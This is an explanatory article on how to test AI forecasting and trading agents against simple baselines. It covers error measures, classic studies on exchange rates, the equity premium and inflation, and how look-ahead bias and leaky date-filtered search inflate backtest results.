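# Can AI agents add value to financial forecasting? How to test automated analysts against simple baselines, and what the tests show

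## What automated analysts forecast and what adding value means

Financial forecasting means estimating numbers that aren't known yet, such as a share's return next month, a company's earnings this quarter, or inflation next year. Investors, companies and central banks pay for these estimates because their decisions depend on them. An automated analyst is a program that produces forecasts, or investment decisions based on them, without a person making each one. Economists and investment firms have run statistical programs of this sort for decades. Newer programs built around large language models, which are trained on huge bodies of text, can also work from news stories and company filings. An automated analyst may still add no value, because much of what these programs produce has a cheap substitute, such as the last published value, the average of professional forecasts, or an index fund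 that holds the whole market.

### What the forecasts are about

Some automated analysts forecast a security's return, which is the change in its price over some period plus any dividend or interest, divided by the starting price. A share that goes from $50 to $51 and pays a 50-cent dividend has returned 3%. The forecast may cover an hour or a year, and it may be only a ranking of shares by expected return.

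Others forecast the figures that companies publish about themselves, chiefly revenue and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast these too, and data firms combine their numbers into a consensus, the average or median forecast. EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026) reports that Robinhood, a retail broker, earned 51 cents a share in the third quarter of 2026, against a consensus of 55. An earnings forecast needs to specify which measure of earnings it predicts. The 51 cents included a 7-cent loss on investments, and the company also gave an "adjusted" figure of 60 cents, as its finance chief explained on the earnings call (a Chinese transcript is in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026)). A forecast of 59 cents would have been eight cents above the first figure but only one cent below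 the adjusted one.

The remaining kind of target is economic statistics such as inflation, gross domestic product (GDP) and employment. Official agencies publish these some weeks after the period they describe, so forecasters can produce a nowcast, an estimate of the current or just-finished period made before the official release. Agencies also revise GDP after publishing it, so a forecaster has to specify which release they are predicting.

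Robinhood (2026) announced plans for earnings contracts, which will let customers trade directly on key company metrics. The price of such a contract is a forecast of the metric, and anyone who wants to profit from their own forecast needs it to be more accurate than the price.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these tasks as a question plus an information set. The question specifies the target, the date or rule that settles it, and the form of the answer. The information set contains everything available strictly before the moment of decision, and a forecast that uses anything else does not count.

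### How a program arrives at a forecast

A statistical model is an equation whose weights a researcher fits to past numbers. Given last quarter's sales, last year's earnings and perhaps the share price, it estimates next quarter's earnings. It takes little computing power to run, but it cannot use a sentence from a press release until someone turns the sentence into a number.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model gathers information with tools, reasons over it and returns a forecast or a trading order. Xu and colleagues see particular value in language-based evidence when an event, such as a policy announcement or a company filing, changes the outlook before the change appears in any numerical series. They also find that current evidence does not establish that language models extend a numerical series more accurately than specialised models. Some designers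 therefore have the language model call a statistical one.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple trading agent that acts after every fifth market close in a simulated market of 56 large US companies. Before each decision, a program gathers daily prices, indicators computed from them, and at most three headlines per company from the previous 72 hours. It then assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt describes the market's condition and lists the agent's cash and shares, but the longest part gives each company's recent returns, price trends and news.

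Wang's agent calls no tools, because its prompt already contains everything it may use. Other designs let the model choose what else it needs. In *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the model scans 20 stocks, picks a few for closer study, and only then receives their market value, price-to-earnings ratio and dividend yield. Xu and colleagues describe the general form as a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model commits to an answer. An agent that goes through the loop once, with answering as its only permitted action, is the same as a single prompt to the model.

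A trading agent has to answer in a form that a program can execute. Wang's agent returns a list of orders in a fixed format, and an empty list means that it keeps what it has. The prompt in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), another trading benchmark, requires a target weight for each position and a confidence between 0 and 1, and does not allow an analytical report. Often the output contains only an order that implies a forecast, so a tester can score only the order. For example, one agent in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) works in four model calls. The second decides whether a piece of bad news changes what the company will earn over the next few years, but the final output is just buy, sell or pass.

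The last step is the trade. Suppose the agent decides to put 8% of a $100,000 portfolio into a share that closed at $50. Wang's simulator fills orders at the next morning's opening price, so if the share opens at $50.50, the $8,000 buys 158 shares. The simulator charges 0.05% of the trade, plus a tenth of the overnight price gap (0.10% here), plus an allowance for the order's own effect on the price, which is negligible at this size. These charges total about $12. The agent loses more by missing the 50-cent overnight rise, which was worth $79 on 158 shares.

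### Three standards of added value

The lowest standard for adding value is to be more accurate than a simple rule. For many series, that rule is the random-walk forecast, which uses the latest value to predict the next one. It requires no analysis, and for slow-moving series it can be hard to improve on.

A higher standard is to be more accurate than professional analysts, who know the simple rules and also have company guidance, industry contacts and each other's published forecasts. Averaging their forecasts cancels some of their individual errors, so the consensus is usually harder to beat than any one analyst.

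The highest standard is to make money after costs, and more than an index fund would have made at similar risk. The usual measure is alpha, the return left after subtracting the contributions of the market and known investment styles. At Wang's minimum charge of 0.05% a trade, an agent that replaces half its portfolio every week pays 2.6% of its capital a year in trading costs, before any charge for price gaps.

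Which standard matters depends on the user. A manufacturer setting next year's wages needs an accurate inflation forecast but will never trade on it. A program that only matches the consensus is still useful if it covers companies that no analyst follows or delivers the forecast a week earlier. An investor who trades on the forecast needs it to beat the consensus.

A program can forecast earnings better than the professionals and still make no trading profit, because the share price may already reflect what it predicts. Suppose a company called Norwick Pumps earned $1.10 a share last quarter. The consensus for this quarter is $1.20, an agent forecasts $1.29, and Norwick reports $1.30. The agent is off by 1 cent, compared with 10 cents for the consensus and 20 cents for the simple rule of repeating last quarter's figure. But two weeks before the report, a rival announced booming pump sales,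 and investors bid Norwick's shares up from $50 to $54. The new price already reflected expected earnings of about $1.30, so it stays at $54 on the day of the report. Anyone who bought at that price because of the agent's forecast gains nothing and loses the trading costs.

If *A* is the reported figure and *m* is the figure the share price already assumes, the price move on the day is roughly proportional to *A* − *m*. The agent's own error is not part of this formula. It matters more that the forecast falls on the correct side of *m*, especially when *A* and *m* are far apart. Nobody can observe *m* directly, and the consensus is only a proxy for it, which was off by 10 cents in Norwick's case.

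Under the same formula, a bad forecaster can make money. Over the next four quarters, a different agent follows Norwick. Just before each report, its owner buys the shares if the agent's forecast is above the consensus and sells them short (a bet that the price will fall) if it is below. This time the share price reflects exactly the consensus.

| Quarter | Consensus | Agent | Reported | Price move | Trade | Gain or loss |
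|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.30 | $1.55 | $1.35 | +4% | Buy | +4% |
| 2 | $1.35 | $1.10 | $1.30 | −4% | Sell short | +4% |
| 3 | $1.35 | $1.60 | $1.32 | −2% | Buy | −2% |
| 4 | $1.40 | $1.65 | $1.46 | +5% | Buy | +5% |

The agent misses by 22 cents on average, while the consensus misses by 5 and repeating the previous quarter's figure misses by 6 or 7. Although the agent is less accurate than both baselines, its trades gain 11% in total, or just under 10% after costs of 0.15% on each purchase and sale. It exaggerates the size of every surprise but gets the direction right three times out of four. Four trades are far too few to tell that from luck. Accuracy and profit can also diverge outside invented examples like this one. Xu and colleagues cite the M6 competition, in which entrants both forecast the performance of financial assets and invested in them, as a case where predictive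 skill did not go together with profitable decisions.

### Why returns are the hardest target

Suppose every investor learned today that Norwick's shares, now at $54, would be worth $60 next Friday. Nobody would sell at $54, and buyers would bid the price up to nearly $60 within minutes. After that, a forecast of a large gain by Friday would be wrong, because investors had already acted on it. Patterns in earnings don't disappear when people notice them. If Norwick sells most of its pumps in spring, when farmers irrigate, it will do so again next spring however many analysts expect it to.

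Economists call the general idea the efficient-market hypothesis. In its basic form, the hypothesis is that prices already reflect the information available to investors, so only unforeseen news moves them. GDP and inflation have no comparable mechanism. Wages and rents adjust slowly, and most of this quarter's economy carries over into the next. Forecasts do affect GDP and inflation a little, as when a central bank raises interest rates because it expects high inflation, but the effect takes months or years.

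Returns are still partly predictable. Investors want compensation for holding risky assets, so shares tend to rise over long periods, and anyone who holds the market gets that gain without forecasting skill. Markets also can't be perfectly efficient. If prices reflected all information, research would earn nothing, investors would stop paying for it, and prices would no longer reflect all information. Some reward must therefore remain for whoever finds or interprets information first. Researchers disagree about how large that reward is and how quickly it disappears.

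Stock prices of big companies seem to adjust to headlines very quickly. In the 2026 price data that Wang examined, any further price move after the first hour following a headline was not measurably above zero. An agent that decides at the close and buys the next morning is too late to catch the move. The finding covers 56 of the most closely watched companies in the world, though, and prices of small companies that few people follow may well adjust more slowly.

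### Who uses financial agents in 2026

Professional firms mostly use agents for research and leave investment decisions to people. In a KPMG survey from June 2026, 51% of banks were piloting AI agents (Almazora, 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*). At UBS, agents can carry out a trade once a financial adviser has approved it, while Morgan Stanley gives its agents no autonomy over portfolio decisions. JPMorgan has come closer to forecasting. Its researchers described eight agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that sort market conditions into four regimes, such as stagflation, and adjust a portfolio's allocation to match.

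Hedge funds are doing similar things with more of their own data. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research, although the firm encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than originate them. Bridgewater's agents draw on a store of more than 100 million documents, which also supports AI-generated macroeconomic forecasts and investment signals, according to Robinson's *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (2026).

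The public gained access more recently. In May 2026 Robinhood let customers connect their own agents to its trading system, as eToro, Public and Coinbase also do. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in late September the company announced agents inside its own app for its roughly 29 million customers. A customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English. The agent can spend only the money in a separate account, and by default the customer approves each trade. Robinhood said that customers had opened over 150,000 such accounts through the earlier connection, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but Robinhood's tools also supply market data, so the number of trades is presumably far smaller.

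Agent accounts still hold little money. According to the call transcript in 金融界, Robinhood customers held more than $250 million in them by late October, on a platform with nearly $400 billion in assets. That is about 0.06% of the total, or roughly $1,700 for each of the 150,000 accounts, and less if the number of accounts had grown since September. Robinhood also offers these customers optional data subscriptions, most of them at $10 a month. One such subscription would cost the average account about 7% of its value a year, and the agent would have to beat an index fund by that much to match it after the fee. Beating the owner's own trading may be easier, since most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform, as Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes.

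## Choosing the baseline and scoring against it

The owner of a Robinhood agent account could have bought an index fund instead, so an index fund is the right baseline for the agent. Most baselines are likewise whatever the user would rely on without the automated analyst. Sometimes a simple rule works better than what the user relies on now, and in that case the rule should be the baseline.

| Target | Baseline | Reason |
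|---|---|---|
| Return on the whole stock market | Average return to date | Shares rise over long periods, so a forecast of zero is too low |
| Return on one share | Zero | One share's own past average is mostly noise |
| Trading profit | An index fund; equal amounts of every share the agent may buy | Anyone can hold either without forecasting |
| Exchange rate | The latest rate | Traders have already acted on what they know |
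| Company earnings | The same quarter a year earlier; the consensus | The first allows for seasons, the second for what professionals know |
| Inflation, jobs, GDP | The past year's figure; an autoregression; survey forecasts; a central bank's nowcast | These series move slowly, and professionals watch them closely |

An autoregression is an equation that forecasts a series using only its own recent values. The equal-amounts portfolio matters when a test limits the agent to a short list of shares. Whoever drew up the list may have chosen unusually good companies, which would benefit this portfolio as much as the agent.

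### Error measures

Suppose a program makes *n* forecasts *F* of outcomes *A*. Its mean squared error is

MSE = (1/*n*) × Σ (*F* − *A*)²

The square root of this, the root mean squared error, is in the same units as the forecast and gives the rough size of a typical miss. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the misses without squaring them. Squaring puts a lot of weight on large misses, so one miss of 10 cents counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 cent.

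The skill score compares two mean squared errors:

skill score = 1 − MSE(method) / MSE(baseline)

A perfect forecaster scores 1 (or 100%), one that ties with the baseline scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Papers on share returns usually call this score the out-of-sample R². "Out-of-sample" means that the researchers test the forecasts on data they did not use to fit the model, since a score on the fitting data overstates the model's accuracy.

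Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that fall on the correct side of a reference value, such as the latest price or the consensus. A forecaster can do well on this measure and still have a very poor skill score. The agent that exaggerated every surprise at Norwick Pumps got the direction right in three of four quarters, but its squared errors were about 20 times those of the consensus, so its skill score was roughly −19.5.

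Directional accuracy needs a baseline too, and 50% is often the wrong one. Stock markets rise in more months than they fall, and companies beat the consensus more often than they miss it, so a program that always answers "up" or "above" will be right more than half the time. For forecasts stated as probabilities, Xu and colleagues list the Brier score as a common measure. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The natural baseline is to always forecast the event's usual frequency.

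### Exchange rates and the no-change forecast

By the late 1970s economists had several models that explained exchange rates using money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances, and these models fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested whether the models could also forecast. They used the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound and the yen, plus a trade-weighted average of the dollar against many currencies. They fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added December 1976, refitted the models, made new forecasts, and repeated this each month to June 1981.

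They also gave the economic models a large advantage. To forecast next year's exchange rate, a model needs next year's money supply and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Meese and Rogoff supplied the true values. The random-walk forecast still had the lowest root mean squared error in nearly every comparison. Here are the twelve-month errors, in approximate percentages, for a version of the models that uses price levels in place of money supplies:

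| Dollar against | Random walk | Flexible-price model | Sticky-price model | Sticky-price model with trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted average | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

In skill scores, that is a range from −19% to −120%. A few of the many variants that Meese and Rogoff tried did beat the random walk, one of them by 2% for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months, but these wins were scattered across currencies and horizons. The random walk itself missed the yen by 18% a year ahead, so a model could beat it and still be too inaccurate to act on.

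One possible explanation for the models' failure was that a few years of data are too short to estimate their weights. Meese and Rogoff's *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983) tested this by trying a wide range of weights taken from economic theory and earlier research instead. The models still did poorly up to a year ahead, although the random walk's lead shrank as the horizon approached twelve months. In a 2013 survey of the research, Rossi still found the random walk without drift (a forecast of no change) to be the toughest benchmark.

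The no-change forecast has a weak version and a strong one. Many economists care about a currency's average over a month, because trade and prices build up over the whole month. The weak version uses May's average as the forecast for June's average, while the strong version uses the last price in May. If a currency climbs steadily from 100 to 104 during May, its average is 102. But it trades at 104 on 31 May, and if nobody can predict where it goes from there, the best forecast for June is 104. Comparing a model with 102 therefore gives it credit for simply using the latest price.

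*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, measures how much this matters. For ordinary exchange rates between two currencies, using the latest daily rate as the forecast one month ahead gave a root mean squared error 24% lower than using last month's average, in the median country. The latest daily rate also got the direction right 71% of the time, measured from last month's average, even though this rule assumes no change from that daily rate.

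The researchers then scored the same model forecasts against both baselines. The best models showed a statistically significant improvement in squared error for up to 80% of countries against last month's average, but for fewer than 5% against the latest daily rate. Practically all of the apparent success therefore came from the choice of baseline. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* traces the use of the more lenient baseline, last month's average, back through decades of research on effective exchange rates, which average a currency against all its trading partners.

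Some results held up against the stricter baseline. For inflation-adjusted effective exchange rates, the best models beat the latest daily value in up to 56% of countries. So some exchange rates are partly predictable, but a test against the weak baseline couldn't have shown which ones.

### Market returns and portfolios

*A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) is the counterpart of Meese and Rogoff's study for the stock market as a whole. The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Earlier research had found many variables that seemed to predict it, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the amount of new shares that companies issue. Welch and Goyal tested them all in the same way. In most of their annual tests, they fitted a regression on one variable to the first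 20 years of data, forecast the next year's premium, added that year to the data and repeated this up to 2005. The baseline was the average premium up to the date of the forecast.

The ratio of dividends to share prices, one of the best-known predictors, explained 0.49% of the variation in-sample, but its out-of-sample skill score was −2.06%, and about −15% over the last 30 years of the test. In the annual data, only one variable, the share of equity in companies' new financing, beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin. Its score was 2.04%, because of good forecasts around the oil shock of 1973–75.

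Welch and Goyal also tried a "kitchen sink" regression with nearly all the variables at once. In-sample, it was among the best models they tested, with an R² of 13.81%. Out of sample, its R² was −139%, and its typical error was about 6 percentage points a year larger than the historical average's. (Both R² figures include a penalty for the number of variables.) The regression had so many weights to estimate from a few decades of annual data that it fitted chance patterns in the past and projected them forward. The same thing can happen to a modern program with hundreds of inputs, which is why a good fit to history is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

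Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables had lost their statistical significance even in-sample, and half of the remainder did poorly out of sample. A small number still worked reasonably well. In a table from an earlier draft, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, the out-of-sample score is negative in 38 of 54 rows, some of which cover the same variable over different periods. The best score, 16.68% for a measure of companies' accounting accruals, is so far above the others that it deserves some suspicion, though it held up in both halves of the data.

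The historical average is a good baseline for the market but a poor one for a single share. Suppose a share returns 0.8% a month on average, with a monthly volatility of 10%. Using the average of its past 60 monthly returns as the forecast adds an estimation error of 10²/60, or about 1.67, to the mean squared error, while forecasting zero adds only 0.8², or 0.64. The share's unpredictable movement contributes another 100 in both cases, so the totals are 101.67 and 100.64. A program that forecasts zero for this share every month therefore has a skill score of 1% against the share's own average, and researchers have based strong claims on smaller scores.

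Estimation error also explains why equal weights are hard to beat. Portfolio theory provides formulas for the best mix of assets, given each asset's expected return, its volatility and how it moves with the others. An investor has to estimate all of these from past data. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods based on such estimates with putting the same amount into every asset, and none was consistently better across seven datasets. They also calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard formula would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to beat equal weights.

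A trading agent therefore has to be compared with both the equal-amounts portfolio and the index fund. Zero profit or the return on cash is much too low a baseline, since an agent that keeps 80% of its money in shares will make money in most years.

### Earnings and economic statistics

Repeating last quarter's earnings is a sensible baseline for a company with steady sales but a poor one for a seasonal business. Suppose a toy retailer earned 20 cents a share in each of the first three quarters of last year and $1.40 in the Christmas quarter, and every figure is 5% higher this year. An agent forecasts all four quarters and misses by 10 cents each time, which is about half the company's profit in an ordinary quarter. Its skill score is 99% against last quarter's figure, but only because that baseline ignores the Christmas peak and misses by more than a dollar twice a year. Its score is about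 −670% against the figure for the same quarter of last year.

The consensus is the tougher baseline, but only if it dates from the same day as the agent's forecast. It changes as analysts revise their forecasts, so an agent that forecasts the day before the report has to be compared with that day's consensus. Using the consensus from three months earlier would repeat the exchange-rate mistake, because the agent would get credit for news that analysts had already used.

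Economists commonly forecast inflation with a Phillips curve, an equation in which low unemployment pushes prices up. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared three groups of forecasts with the simple rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. The forecasts came from a textbook Phillips curve, more elaborate statistical models, and Federal Reserve staff. As with exchange rates, none was more accurate than the simple rule over roughly the previous 15 years of US data. The forecasts also did no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

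Last year's figure is only a minimum baseline, because a central bank or a pension fund has better forecasts available. Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia*, reviewed other researchers' tests of language models on inflation. Some used the random walk or an autoregression as the baseline, others a survey of professional forecasters, and others the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's nowcast. The choice of baseline can change the result, as language models outperformed the random walk in one of these studies and lost to the Cleveland nowcast in another. Garavito-Acosta and colleagues recommend testing against all three of simple statistical rules, serious econometric or machine-learning models, and the forecasts of experts or institutions.

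Another baseline for a system that contains a language model is the same system with the model removed. Xu and colleagues cite a study that removed the language model from several forecasting programs and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. Even if those programs beat other baselines, the language model wasn't the reason.

### How much a small skill score is worth

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argued that even a monthly skill score of half a percent could be worth a lot to an investor. They were replying to an early draft by Welch and Goyal.

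Take an investor who divides money between the stock market and Treasury bills. A standard rule for someone who dislikes variance is to put into shares a fraction equal to the expected return above the bill rate, divided by γ times the variance, where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Without any forecast, the expected return and therefore the fraction stay constant, and the investor's average gain over Treasury bills comes to *S*²/γ, where *S* is the market's Sharpe ratio. An investor with a forecast of skill *R*² buys more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low. The average gain is then (*S*² + *R*²) / (γ(1 − *R*²)). Dividing the second gain by the first and subtracting one gives the proportional improvement:

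*R*²/(1 − *R*²) × (1 + *S*²)/*S*²

For US shares the monthly *S*² is about 0.012. With a monthly *R*² of 0.5%, the first factor is 0.00503 and the second is 84.3, so the investor's average gain rises by about 42%. If γ is 3, it rises from 0.40% a month to 0.57%, an increase of about 2 percentage points a year. Such a small *R*² has a large effect because it should be compared with *S*², which is also small. Most of the market's movement in any one month is noise, and the average premium is small by comparison.

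Some of the improvement comes from taking more risk. The investor with the forecast sometimes holds bigger positions, and the portfolio's average variance also rises by 42%. If the investor scaled positions back to the original volatility, average return would still rise by about 19%, which is a lot for such a small score. The formula also assumes that the investor has no trading costs, can borrow as much as the rule requires, and knows in advance that the forecast has that much skill.

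Welch and Goyal accepted that a small monthly edge can be valuable, and calculated what real predictors would have earned. Following Campbell and Thompson, they set negative forecasts to zero and capped the investment in shares at 150% of the investor's money. The best two variables were worth about 0.14% a month, or 1.7% a year, after allowing for risk but before trading costs. One was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The strategy that used it sat at the 150% cap in 59% of months, and about half of its gain came from holding a lot of shares while shares did well. Another variable, built from consumption, wealth and income, was worth 0.06% a month if the investor had the data immediately, but cost the investor 0.12% a month once Welch and Goyal delayed it by one month to allow for the government's publication schedule. They also noted that none of the models had done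 well over the last three decades.

Both sides agree on the algebra, and an analyst can accept both points. A score of 0.5% is worth having if it is real. But a forecast of zero scores twice that when the baseline is a single share's own five-year average, so a mistake in choosing the baseline can produce the whole effect. It also takes a long record to distinguish such a small edge from luck.

### When to depart from the baseline

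Anyone who has a baseline can start from it and ask how far to move away. Call the difference between the outcome and the baseline the surprise, and suppose for now that it always has the same size *s*. A forecaster departs from the baseline by *m* and picks the right direction with probability *q*. When the direction is right, the remaining error is *s* − *m*, and when it is wrong the error grows to *s* + *m*. The expected squared error is

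*q*(*s* − *m*)² + (1 − *q*)(*s* + *m*)² = *s*² − 2*sm*(2*q* − 1) + *m*²

The baseline's squared error is *s*². The forecaster does better only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

*m* < 2*s*(2*q* − 1)

The best departure is half of that limit, *s*(2*q* − 1), and it produces a skill score of (2*q* − 1)².

| Chance of the right direction | Departure must be below | Best departure | Skill score at the best departure |
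|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 55% | 0.2*s* | 0.1*s* | 1% |
| 60% | 0.4*s* | 0.2*s* | 4% |
| 75% | 1.0*s* | 0.5*s* | 25% |

If an agent is right about the direction of earnings surprises 55% of the time, and a company's results typically land 5 cents from the consensus, the agent's best forecast is half a cent from the consensus. Moving more than 1 cent away makes its forecasts less accurate than the consensus on average. With a consensus of $1.30, for example, a forecast of $1.33 is too far away, even though the agent has some information about the direction. An agent that moves the full 5 cents has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the consensus.

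The limit depends heavily on the error measure. With surprises of equal size, the mean absolute error improves for any departure below 2*qs*. At 55% that is 1.1*s*, more than five times the limit under squared error. For someone who trades only on whether the forecast is above or below the consensus, the size of the departure makes no difference. So a tester should choose the error measure before seeing the results, based on what the user will do with the forecast.

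Real surprises vary in size. The limit still holds if *s* is the average size of a surprise, provided the forecaster is no more or less likely to be right when the surprise is large. The best possible skill score is lower, by roughly a third if surprises follow a bell curve. In that case, Campbell and Thompson's 0.5% corresponds to a forecaster who always departs from the baseline by the same amount and gets the direction right in a little over 54% of months.

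Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails the true limit can be higher or lower than the formula's. At Norwick the average surprise was 4.75 cents and the exaggerating agent was right about the direction 75% of the time, so the formula gives a limit of 4.75 cents. The true limit over those four quarters was 6.5 cents, because the agent's one wrong call happened to fall on the smallest surprise. If the agent had kept its directions but moved only 3 cents from the consensus each time instead of 25, its skill score would have been 0.44 instead of −19.5.

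The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a program that extends recent trends is right nine times in a row, with surprises of 1 cent each, and then misses a turning point that produces a surprise of 20 cents in the other direction. The average surprise is 2.9 cents and directional accuracy is 90%, so the formula would allow a departure of up to 4.6 cents. But any departure of a fixed size, however small, would have made the squared error worse over those ten quarters.

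## Keeping the outcome out of the test

A skill score doesn't measure forecasting ability if the forecaster already had the answer. Live forecasts avoid this problem, but testing them takes months or years. Most tests of automated analysts are therefore backtests, in which the tester requests a forecast as of a past date and already knows the result. If information from after that date reaches the method, the method gains false accuracy, called look-ahead bias. Statistical models can have this bias too. In one study, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) seemed to forecast earnings better than analysts, but a leak of later information invalidated the result. Language models have an additional problem because their training text may describe the outcome.

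### How the future gets in

On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up about 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price rose or fell. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A backtest that shows this model the loan headline and asks for a forecast may therefore only test its memory of the price change.

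Timing errors in news data do similar damage. Suppose a company publishes strong results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. Its shares closed at $50 and open the next morning at $53. If the tester matches news to prices by calendar date, the backtest buys at the $50 close, which was no longer available when the news came out. Wang found that a simple headline rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) a trade with this mistake and lost 6.7 basis points without it. An article can also state the outcome. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an article reporting that Apple's shares "surged 5% into the close", which is no use for forecasting that day's return. Big events also produce articles for days, so the review recommends keeping all the articles about one event together, in either the fitting data or the testing data.

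Revisions to economic data can leak later information into a backtest. Suppose an agency first reports that GDP grew 0.5% in a quarter, and a year later changes the figure to −0.3%. A backtest that uses today's database gives the program the −0.3%, which no forecaster had at the time. Publication delays matter too. For example, the consumption variable stopped helping investors once Welch and Goyal delayed it by a month. A tester can give a language model the correct first releases and still not know which figures the model uses. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) cites research in which models recalled past GDP growth as a mixture of first releases and later revisions.

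The choice of shares can also leak the outcome into a test. Wang's 56 large companies, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. Wang chose companies that are large today, so the list leaves out any that were large in 2020 and have since shrunk or failed. An agent that buys at random from such a list will tend to beat the index, though not a portfolio that holds every company on the list in equal amounts.

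Live web search is perhaps the easiest leak to overlook, because search engines' date filters seem to prevent it. In *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on equity research, an agent searched for pages from before 24 March 2026 and received one dated 2 July that gave Tesla's actual second-quarter deliveries. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the filters on Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 forecasting questions each, all with known outcomes. The filtered results included at least one page with major later information for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. They included the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively.

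These leaks made the forecasts look much more accurate. A language model that worked from leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), and one that worked from badly leaking pages scored 0.10. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the model had almost no skill without the leaks.

Websites often update an old page without changing its date, or add links to recent stories beside an old article. Sometimes the date in the page's code is wrong. The absence of news can also be a clue, for example when no page mentions an event that would have made headlines. The ranking of results also leaks information about later events, because those events affect which articles appear, even when each article is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022 returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle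 East, although the date only became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict in 2023.

### ChatMacro: one prompt, asked in advance and afterwards

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and two universities, asked the same model the same questions both live and in retrospect. They used GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when they set up the project in April 2024, without web access. Each prompt gave a current date, asked for year-on-year US consumer price inflation in that month and each of the next twelve, and told the model not to use information unavailable on that date.

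From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, a program sent this prompt every hour with the true date, so the outcomes did not exist yet. In October 2025 the researchers sent it again, once for each day from January 2019 to April 2024. This was a pseudo out-of-sample test, because the outcomes were already public and only the prompt's wording was meant to keep the model from using them. Alam and colleagues took April 2023 as the end of GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge, as OpenAI had announced, though OpenAI's documentation gives December 2023.

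For each month, they averaged the model's forecasts of that month's inflation and compared the result with the average of the daily nowcasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The typical miss reported below is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Months | Forecasts made | Typical miss: GPT-4 Turbo | Typical miss: Cleveland Fed | Ratio of mean squared errors | Wrong direction: GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction: Cleveland Fed |
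|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 – Apr 2023 | In retrospect, before the cutoff | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 – Apr 2024 | In retrospect, after the cutoff | 0.48 | 0.13 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 – Jun 2025 | Live | 0.28 | 0.10 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The model's forecasts were worse than the Cleveland nowcast in every period, but the gap was by far the smallest in the months its training text covered. The model's skill scores against the nowcast in the three rows are −1.2, −11.8 and −6.3.

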